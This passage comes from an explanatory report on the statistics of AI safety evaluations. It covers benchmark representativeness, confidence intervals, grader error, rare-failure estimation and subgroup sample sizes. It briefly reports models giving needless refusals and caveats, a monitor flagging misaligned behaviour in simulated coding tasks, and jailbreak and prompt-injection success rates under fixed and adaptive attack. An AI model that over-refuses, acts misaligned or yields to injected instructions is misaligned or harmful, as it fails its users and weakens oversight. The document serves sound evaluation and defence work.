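
When we weight each kind of prompt, we assume that the test prompts of that kind represent real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used adversarial collections, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 opening messages that real users sent to chatbots, taken from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured the similarity of the texts both by shared words and by embeddings.

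The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the real messages was only about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. Some gap is expected, because harmful requests cover a narrow range of subjects and real messages cover nearly everything. More surprisingly, on other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real messages. Choosing one rather than the other as the adversarial prompts might therefore change the measured rate.

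Kaur cautions that the comparison shows that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but not how far they are from real attacks. An adversarial collection could be unlike everyday messages and still closely resemble what attackers send, as its writers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

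A good result on one distribution of prompts does not limit how often a system could fail on another. A system might handle all 520 AdvBench prompts safely and still fail often on a kind of request that is common in use but missing from AdvBench. To rule this out, the evaluator needs evidence that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter.

Developers can look for such evidence in their own conversation logs. OpenAI drew on real use for its Production Benchmarks, a set of challenging conversations. It introduced them after its models had begun to score so well on an earlier set that the scores showed little progress. OpenAI built the new set around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses.

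OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra warns that error rates on these benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about the tests for users under 18, which also concentrate on difficult cases. Selecting difficult cases raises the error rate, and so does testing the model without the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Multiplying the error rate by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of errors in actual use.

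The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models, but the comparisons need some care. The items come from cases that OpenAI's earlier models handled badly, and any test is unfair to the model used to choose its items, so the benchmarks may favour a new model over the old ones. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and data change.

OpenAI also ran a test on GPT-6 Astra that comes closer to measuring how often failures happen in use, because its tasks follow real use instead of the model's past mistakes. It simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and counted how often a monitor flagged misaligned behaviour. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these rates are based on the work of OpenAI's staff,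 which may differ a good deal from other people's, and they depend on what the monitor detects.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to logs like these. NIST tried a different approach in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024. The pilot examined language-model applications at three levels. Model testing checked whether an application could do what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it much as they would in normal life. One scenario called for an application that could discuss television series knowledgeably without giving away the plot.

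ARIA's design avoids having to guess a mixture. It uses red teaming to test the application under attack and field testing to observe ordinary use, and it keeps the two results separate. Field testing is limited because people who knowingly volunteer for a study are unlikely to be planning a crime or to reveal that they are in crisis. A few hundred sessions can show that an application often irritates or misleads its users, but they would probably miss a harm that occurs once in ten thousand sessions.

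### Why tests contain so many adversarial prompts

Rare failures also explain why evaluators fill their tests with adversarial prompts. System A in the example above fails on one ordinary prompt in 10,000. By Kaur's calculation, a system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 prompts without failing, so an evaluator could spend a lot of money on ordinary prompts and learn very little.

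Kaur's main result generalises this point. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system fails at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and the system passes all 520 prompts in a test the size of AdvBench. If the worrying rate is 1%, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is strong evidence. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, and at 0.01% the odds hardly change. Even passing 100,000 prompts would less than double the odds if the worrying rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

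Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures but close to useless for certifying that rare, catastrophic ones don't occur. Kaur checked whether eight existing test sets could detect a halving of the failure rate. Four could do so reliably when the starting rate was 8%, but none could when it was 1%. Hard prompts are attractive because they make systems fail more often, which lets an evaluator tell systems apart with fewer items.

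Kaur shows that how informative a prompt is depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems respond to it, so harder prompts are not always more informative. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. If another attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failures raise them less than one failure of the first attack.

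These percentages are illustrative, and evaluators seldom know the real ones. Kaur recommends measuring the first by running the attack on a reference model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. But the comparison can guide the choice of items even without exact figures. If a set of adversarial prompts succeeds about as often on a carefully trained model as on one with little safety training, it is a poor way to rank the models in between.

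### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The adversarial violation rate also depends on whether attackers may learn from the system's responses. In a fixed attack test, every system gets the same prompts, written in advance. In an adaptive one, a person or program uses each response to revise the next attempt. In PRISM Eval's pilot, the attack success rate was 8% before any adjustment and 78% after a few rounds of it, so two evaluators could put very different rates into the weighted formula for the same system.

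Fixed prompts are easy to repeat and allow a fair comparison between systems, as long as none of those systems was used to select the prompts. However, they measure resistance only to attacks that somebody has already thought of. Adaptive attacks better reflect what a determined person would do, but the result depends on the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts. If one system faces a better attacker than another, the comparison is unfair even if both attackers followed the same instructions.

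OpenAI reports both kinds for GPT-6 Astra. Its fixed set contains prompts written by attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so it is possible to see whether the new model has learned something general or only how to resist familiar attackers. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores are expected, because the attackers targeted those models.

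In the adaptive test, attackers adjust their approach over several turns of conversation with the model. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With ten attempts, for instance, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all ten. This is much stricter than averaging over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, as on the adversarial prompts given to system A, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 67% of the time. For system B the figure would be 41%.

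Even if each attack rarely works, an attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in one set of tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be much lower, because many real attempts probe the same weakness and tend to succeed or fail together. A reader can't judge an attack success rate without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

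Because of the same dependence, evaluators should count a hundred messages from one attacker, each based on the last response, as one attack campaign and not a hundred separate trials. Kaur calls counting every message the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the calculations above, because it makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. A second independent trial requires a different person or a fresh run of the software, with no access to what the first attacker learned.

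### Borderline prompts and needless refusals

A developer can improve its system's score on adversarial prompts by making the system refuse more. Borderline prompts measure how often the system also refuses safe requests. XSTest, one of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, has 250 safe prompts for this purpose, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A system that reacts to the word instead of the request will refuse, which counts as a failure here but would count as a success on an adversarial prompt.

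An evaluator shouldn't combine needless refusals and violations into a single rate. If a system refused everything, its combined rate would depend only on how many prompts of each kind the test contained. A score that counts only violations, like AILuminate's, doesn't measure whether a system answers harmless questions, so a buyer who wants a helpful chatbot needs a second test.

OpenAI checks for unnecessary caveats and a judgmental tone as well as outright refusals, since a response can answer a question about alcohol and still lecture the person who asked. It plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Improving on both is better evidence of progress than a higher score on either alone, which a developer could get just by making the model stricter or more permissive.

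Later models show how hard it is to keep both. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted those models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports a slight rise in needless refusals on difficult prompts for the version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. These are different versions, so the rise may be unrelated to the adjustment. A test without borderline prompts would have missed it.

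The mixture also matters because harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones. Suppose that, of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain a harmful request and 2,000 contain a harmless request that resembles one. A stricter filter cuts violations from 10% to 5% of the harmful requests but raises refusals from 2% to 5% of the similar harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the filter looks like an improvement, because violations fall by five percentage points and refusals rise by only three. In the 100,000 conversations, however, it prevents five violations and causes 60 more needless refusals. That may well be justified if the violations concern weapons, but probably not if they concern mild insults.

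Writers can make borderline items more useful by pairing each with a similarly worded harmful prompt on the same subject. A system that only reacts to keywords will then get one of each pair wrong. The test set also needs harmful items that don't sound alarming, because otherwise a system that misses them would still score well. OpenAI, for example, tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, though the conversation as a whole may make it clear.

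Whether a prompt is borderline also depends on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when it believes a user is under 18. A system can therefore be right to answer a prompt from an adult and decline the same prompt from a child. Each test item has to specify the assumed user, or the grader can't tell a needless refusal from a correct one.

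### Publishing a result that readers can reweight

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by settling the mixture before seeing any scores. The evaluator should first write down what the headline number is meant to measure, the weights that follow from that, and a source for each weight. If the weights come from traffic, the evaluator should name the product, the users and the dates, since WildChat's proportions may be wrong for a school or a bank. If they come from a judgement about severity, the evaluator should say who made it.

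The next step is to collect enough prompts of each kind to measure it separately, whatever its weight, and to publish a rate for each kind. This is the violation rate for ordinary and adversarial prompts, and the rate of needless refusals for borderline ones. The evaluator should report fixed and adaptive attacks separately and state the number of attempts. If it combines violation rates into one score, it should publish the weights alongside the score.

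Finally, the evaluator should recalculate the ranking under other weights that a reasonable reader might choose, including a much smaller and a much larger share of attacks and more weight on severe harms. Some systems will be ahead under all of these weights, and the evaluator can say so with more confidence. For the others, the evaluator should report the point at which the order changes. For example, A has a lower violation rate than B if fewer than about four prompts in a thousand are adversarial, and B has the lower rate if more are.

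## How many items the test needs

The number of items a test needs depends on the claim the result has to support. A few hundred are enough to show that a chatbot's violation rate is closer to 10% than to 20%, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes thousands. An evaluator should therefore decide on the claim first and calculate the number of items from it.

### The margin of error around a violation rate

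Two random samples of prompts will rarely give exactly the same violation rate. The standard error measures how large these chance differences tend to be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for results that are either pass or fail:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured violation rate and n is the number of items. An approximate 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a chatbot violates the rules on 240 of 12,000 items, the rate is 2%, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, and the interval is about 1.75% to 2.25%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so about 3,000 items would have measured the same rate to within half a percentage point.

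This formula fails when there are few violations. If a system passes every item, p is zero and so is the standard error, which would imply certainty that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worse for safety tests, because their true violation rates are often near 0%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%. A system with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 items without a violation, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. The formula can be unreliable even with 1,000 items because its accuracy depends on the number of violations, and here the evaluator expects only one.

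Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which stays usable near zero:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If there are no violations in 1,000 items, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 0.38%. The Wilson interval is closer to the simpler formula's when failures are common. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies, proposes that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals. Its example is a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That is the Wilson interval, and the simpler formula would give 76% to 90%.

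### Showing that a rate is below 0.1%

A buyer who wants to know that a rate is below some limit only needs the upper end of the range. When a system passes every item, a short calculation gives it exactly. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of passing n independent items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the true rate were above this limit, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. (It is slightly lower than the top of the Wilson interval above because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

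AILuminate's grade of Excellent requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3,000 items without a single violation to show at 95% confidence that a system's true rate is below 0.1%. AILuminate has 1,000 official items per hazard, so even a perfect result on one hazard can show only that the rate for that hazard is below 0.3%.

Each violation raises the number of items needed:

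| Violations found | Items needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |
| 6 | About 11,850 |
| 12 | About 19,450 |

A system that barely earns Excellent, with 12 violations on all 12,000 items, has a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.16%. The limit would fall below 0.1% only with six violations or fewer. MLCommons bases the grade on the measured rate and doesn't claim 95% confidence, but a buyer could easily take Excellent to mean that the true rate is below 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 0.15% would still have 12 violations or fewer in about 9% of tests.

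The evaluator also has to consider how often a system that meets the limit would fail the test. A system whose true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 items without a violation only 22% of the time. With 12,000 items and up to six violations allowed, it would pass 61% of the time, and with 19,450 items and up to 12 allowed, it would pass 82% of the time. Three thousand is the fewest items that could support the claim, and an evaluator who expects a few violations should plan for several times as many.

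### Why ten variants are not ten items

These calculations assume that the items are independent. MLCommons let its suppliers write variants of a new seed prompt, and a system that mishandles one variant is more likely to mishandle the others. Ten variants of one prompt therefore provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians call such a group of variants a cluster.

If every family has m variants and r is the correlation between results within a family, then n items are worth about

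n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose that 12,000 prompts came from 1,200 seeds, with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about 2,200 independent prompts. A perfect result would then give an upper limit of about 0.14%, where the rule of three applied to all 12,000 would give 0.025%. An evaluator can't measure the correlation between failures when there are none, so it is safer in that case to count only the seeds, which raises the limit to 0.25%.

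Miller calculated how much accounting for clusters increased the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on three existing tests of reading and mathematics. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, it rose by a tenth. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Multilingual safety tests can have the same problem, because translating 1,000 prompts into ten languages doesn't produce 10,000 independent items.

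An evaluator can get the right interval by resampling the test questions instead of using a formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions that have several paraphrases. It repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, recalculates the result for each draw, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method works poorly on small tests. It also can't produce an upper limit from a perfect result, because every redrawn sample would be perfect too.

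### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems respond to the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item, which removes much of the chance variation. If the test happens to contain many hard prompts, both systems will do worse, and the difference between them will change less than either score. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

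where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between the systems' results. If the systems tend to fail on the same items, r is positive and the standard error shrinks.

Suppose that system A has 20 violations on 1,000 items and system B has 10. If the evaluator knows only these totals, the 95% interval for the difference of one percentage point runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the systems might be equally safe. Now suppose that both systems failed on the same eight items, A alone failed on 12, and B alone failed on two. A paired analysis, which compares the systems item by item, narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 1.7 points, which is good evidence that B is safer. The evaluator needs about 1,100 items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size with a paired analysis, compared with about 2,300 without one.

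In this example, the paired comparison shows a difference between A and B even though their separate confidence intervals overlap, at 1.3% to 3.1% for A and 0.5% to 1.8% for B. Overlap alone therefore doesn't rule out a difference, although the AAIMES Network suggests that it may leave no statistical reason to think one model is better. Readers of a results page usually see only the totals, so the evaluator should calculate and publish the paired differences.

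### Repeated trials

An evaluator who can't afford more items might run each existing item several times. How much this helps depends on why the system fails. Miller divides the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (differences between items + randomness within items / K) / n

K is the number of trials per item. More items reduce both parts of the variance, but more trials per item reduce only the part that comes from randomness within items. In an invented example where a system's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, running two trials per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. No number of trials could cut it by more than two thirds.

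Running each item a second time adds nothing if a chatbot with a 2% violation rate always fails on the same 2% of prompts, but it is worth as much as running a new item if the chatbot has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt. The actual benefit could fall anywhere between these extremes. A pilot that runs a few hundred items several times would show which one is closer to the truth.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to make its responses less random. Doing so would change the system under test and might change its violation rate.

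Repeated trials can also narrow the intervals around accuracy estimates. NIST's *New Report* compares three ways of calculating these intervals, using results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). For estimates of accuracy on all similar questions, not only those in the test, treating each question's result as one observation gave valid but wide intervals. Using several trials per question made them narrower, and a generalized linear mixed model made them narrower still, with similar estimates of accuracy.

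A mixed model estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Using this method on GPQA-Diamond, the researchers also found that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the systems, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the systems. In a safety test, the same analysis could identify prompts that are much harder than their writers intended, some of which might be broken.

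The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, which NIST recommends that evaluators disclose. AI models get many questions wrong on tests like these three. A safety test with six violations in 12,000 items provides far fewer failures for fitting a mixed model, so the assumptions would affect the result more.

### Errors made by the grader

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. But adding items to a test does not reduce grader error, which Ghosh and colleagues rank as AILuminate's largest source of uncertainty. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, it will keep doing so however many responses it grades.

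Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with this by having people label a small sample of responses to find out how often the grader is wrong. Let t be the share of real violations that the grader flags, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then f(1 − p) + tp, where p is the true rate. Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

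Suppose a system violates the rules on 120 of 12,000 items, or 1%. The grader flags 95% of violations and 2% of acceptable responses, so it catches 114 violations but also flags about 238 acceptable responses. The measured rate is therefore 2.93%, nearly three times the true rate. The correction gives (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%), which is 1%.

The correction works perfectly here because the example uses the grader's exact error rates. In practice the evaluator has to estimate them. If people had checked the grader on 500 acceptable responses and 100 violating ones, the uncertainty from those checks would widen the margin around the 1% from about 0.3 percentage points to about 1.3. The estimate would then be no more precise than one from people judging about 210 randomly chosen responses without the grader. Feng and colleagues prove that adding a large set of machine verdicts beats using the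 human labels alone only if the grader is good enough. The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new system's responses as on the ones people checked.

A limit as low as 0.1% requires a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, a system that never violates the rules would get about 12 flags on 12,000 items, which is the entire allowance for an Excellent rating. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 responses that people had confirmed were acceptable, with none flagged by the grader. It is probably less work for people to review every response the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. If the grader flags too much, as AILuminate's does, reviewing the flagged responses should catch most of the errors.

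In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the verdicts depend on the choice of grader. Four models responded to 36 of AILuminate's demonstration prompts, giving 141 usable responses. Three language models graded each response many times, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings. Disagreement between the graders about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%. The usual standard error, which ignores these disagreements, was 43% too small.

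Messing projects that doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 39%, while using one grader instead of three would about double it. Having the same graders judge the same responses again would barely reduce the variance. MLCommons already combines several graders, so its error may be smaller than that of the single graders in this experiment. The percentages would also differ for systems with more or fewer violations.

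The wording of the grader's instructions matters more for some hazards than for others. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions on six models' responses to HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Kaur also studied. On copyright items, the measured rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across versions. The rankings of the safest and least safe models almost never changed, but some in between did. Evaluators have to decide in the grading rules whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text counts as a violation, because adding items won't settle such questions.

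### Failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling

A system that handles a prompt safely once may fail on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers let it vary its wording and sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

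Ten thousand responses per prompt is too expensive for most tests, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which made harmful responses more common. They then sampled from the unsafe version and gave each harmful response a weight equal to

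probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of samples gives the estimate for the original model. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it should appear about 50 times, and each appearance has a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably not have included this response.

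The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, though, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. If the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the original would give, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the problem. Ordinary sampling can't check the very lowest estimates, because an event with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 10,000 samples.

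Grader error also makes such low probabilities hard to measure. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. Some of the requests that seemed to draw a rare harmful response may therefore have drawn none. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes.

They also found that a precise estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the result for a slightly different one. They had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

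Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this was easier than predicting the risks of new requests. An evaluator worried about rare failures still needs many different prompts and many samples of each.

### When ten items are enough

Some recent results seem to contradict this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that about ten well-chosen items could approximately reproduce a model's score on each of three safety benchmarks, which have between 296 and 1,318 items. The models' rankings on the ten items also correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement) with their rankings on the full benchmarks.

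The researchers collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. For each item they estimated its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. In item response theory, a method from educational testing, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item is most informative when the model has about an even chance of passing it. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of the model's ability after each response and picks the next item to match that estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models whose responses they had not used to calibrate the items. With ten adaptively chosen items, the error in the estimated scores was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well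 or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings on six benchmarks. Wherever the short tests could reach a rank correlation above 0.9, they cut the cost by at least 80%. A developer could use tests like these to compare dozens of versions of a model during training, when running 12,000 items on each would be too slow.

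A short test can reproduce a full benchmark's score because it draws on the results of all the models that took the full benchmark. If models that pass certain hard items nearly always pass the easier ones, the evaluator can skip the easier ones and predict the results. The prediction depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the same items may not remain informative for future models. They also note that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

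A short test also can't establish that violations are rare. Without the borrowed information, ten random items with no violations would only show that the rate is below 26%. The borrowed information improves the estimate of the benchmark score, but it can't reveal a new weakness on items that nobody ran. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed any item on which all the AI models had the same result before fitting their statistical models, because such items don't help to rank the AI models. If a new model started giving instructions for a crime that every earlier model had refused to help with, the items that could have caught this might already have been removed.

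## How many items a subgroup needs

A test set large enough to measure the overall violation rate can still have too few items in one language, or about one hazard, to measure the rate there precisely. If 120 of 12,000 items are in Swahili and the system passes all of them, its true violation rate in Swahili could still be as high as 2.5%. Evaluators therefore need to choose a number of items for each subgroup they plan to report on.

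Most subgroups in safety tests are groups of items. The evaluator can sort items by hazard, language, the type of user the prompt imitates, or the people the prompt mentions. For example, one prompt may ask for insults about women and another for insults about men. Other subgroups are groups of people who use the system, such as the older participants in a field test. The two kinds are easy to confuse. A prompt written in the voice of a 15-year-old shows how a chatbot treats messages like that one, but real 15-year-olds may write quite differently.

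An evaluator can enlarge a subgroup of items by commissioning more items, but a subgroup of people also needs enough different people. Suppose ten people over 70 each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. By the same formula that applies to variants of a prompt, the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 92 independent ones. More conversations from these ten people could never raise that above 100. If 200 people had five conversations each, the same total would give about as much information as 710 independent conversations.

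### What a perfect result shows in a small subgroup

The table gives the 95% upper limit on the violation rate when a system passes every item in a subgroup. The last column shows how likely the evaluator is to see at least one violation if the true rate is 2%.

| Items in the subgroup | Upper limit after no violations | Chance of seeing a violation if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
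| 30 | 9.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost 100% |

Some safety benchmarks have so many categories that the number of prompts in each is near the top of this table. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 10 prompts in each of 44 categories. The numbers are equal because earlier datasets had many prompts about fraud and sexual content but few about self-harm. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides 5,694 prompts among 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. DiagSafe, introduced in *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 3,489 English and Chinese prompts under 84 labels. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) has fewer, larger categories, with 110 prompts for each of 10 kinds of medical misuse.

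| Benchmark | Prompts per category | Upper limit after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| *SORRY-Bench* | 10 | 26% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | About 18 | 15% |
| DiagSafe | About 42 | 7% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | 110 | 2.7% |
| AILuminate | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The figure for AIR-Bench is optimistic. Zeng and colleagues started with 5 to 10 base prompts per category and had a language model reword each one twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, so 18 prompts cover about six ideas in three wordings each. If each idea counts only once, the upper limit is 39%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, still uses the benchmark's categories.

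Testing more models doesn't make up for having too few prompts. Zeng and colleagues found that the 22 models they tested generally refused fewer requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. But every model received the same few prompts about cutting, so the pattern may come from those particular prompts rather than the subject.

Small categories are still useful for finding faults. One violation in ten prompts shows that a system can fail on a subject, and a developer can then investigate with more prompts. But ten clean responses give a buyer very little reason to think the system is safe on that subject.

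### Finding a difference between two subgroups

About 140 items are enough to measure a violation rate of 10% to within five percentage points. Detecting a difference between a subgroup with a 10% rate and one with a 5% rate takes about 430 items in each. The comparison takes more items partly because both measured rates contain chance error, which makes the difference between them less certain than either rate. Also, a test just large enough for the expected difference to be statistically significant would miss it about half the time. With 430 items per subgroup, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power).

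Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of items in both subgroups. For violation rates, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁)/s + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − s)) / (d − t)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected violation rates, s is the share of items in the first subgroup, d is the expected difference and t is the largest difference that the evaluator would tolerate. With rates of 5% and 10%, subgroups of equal size and a tolerance of zero, n is about 860, or 430 items in each subgroup. Rates of 1% and 2% require about 2,300 items in each subgroup. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, Kaur gives a figure of 4,670 per subgroup. With 1,000 items per hazard, AILuminate can reliably distinguish a hazard with a 2% violation rate only from one with a rate of about 4.2% or more.

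Allowing a tolerance increases the number of items needed. If the evaluator accepts a difference of two points and wants to show that the real difference of five points exceeds that tolerance, each subgroup needs about 1,200 items instead of 430.

A test that finds no significant difference between subgroups doesn't show that they are equal, because it may have had too few items to detect a difference. Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal audit might instead require evidence that the difference is within the tolerance. If both true rates are 5%, showing that one subgroup's rate is less than two percentage points worse than the other's takes about 1,500 items in each subgroup.

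A small group can also seem to have a different error rate when it doesn't. In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025) simulated predictions about students, gave every group the same error rate, and measured how much one group's false positive rate differed from everyone else's. With 10 students in the group, the middle 90% of results ranged from 10.5 percentage points lower to 18.7 points higher. With 500 students, the range was 1.9 points lower to 2.8 points higher. Choi and colleagues note that some published studies use 10 as the minimum group size, and that one study's data included only four Native American students.

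The usual formulas for intervals are also less reliable in small groups. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on clinical models, intervals came closer to their stated reliability once a group had about 200 cases.

Comparing two subgroups usually takes more items than comparing two systems, because two systems can respond to the same items, but subgroups normally contain different ones. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) make this point about medical images in *meval*. But when the subgroups differ in only one detail, such as the person named in the prompt, the evaluator can write two versions of each prompt and compare the pairs. If a system fails on both versions of 4% of the prompts, only on the first version of 1%, and only on the second version of 6%, the failure rates are again 5% and 10%. About 220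 pairs are enough to detect that difference. Pairing can also work for translations, but not for comparing hazards, because a prompt about fraud has no exact counterpart about suicide.

### Many comparisons

An evaluator who makes many comparisons will probably find a difference that isn't real, even with enough items for any one comparison. When there are no true differences, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Comparing every pair of AILuminate's 12 hazards would take 66 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance.

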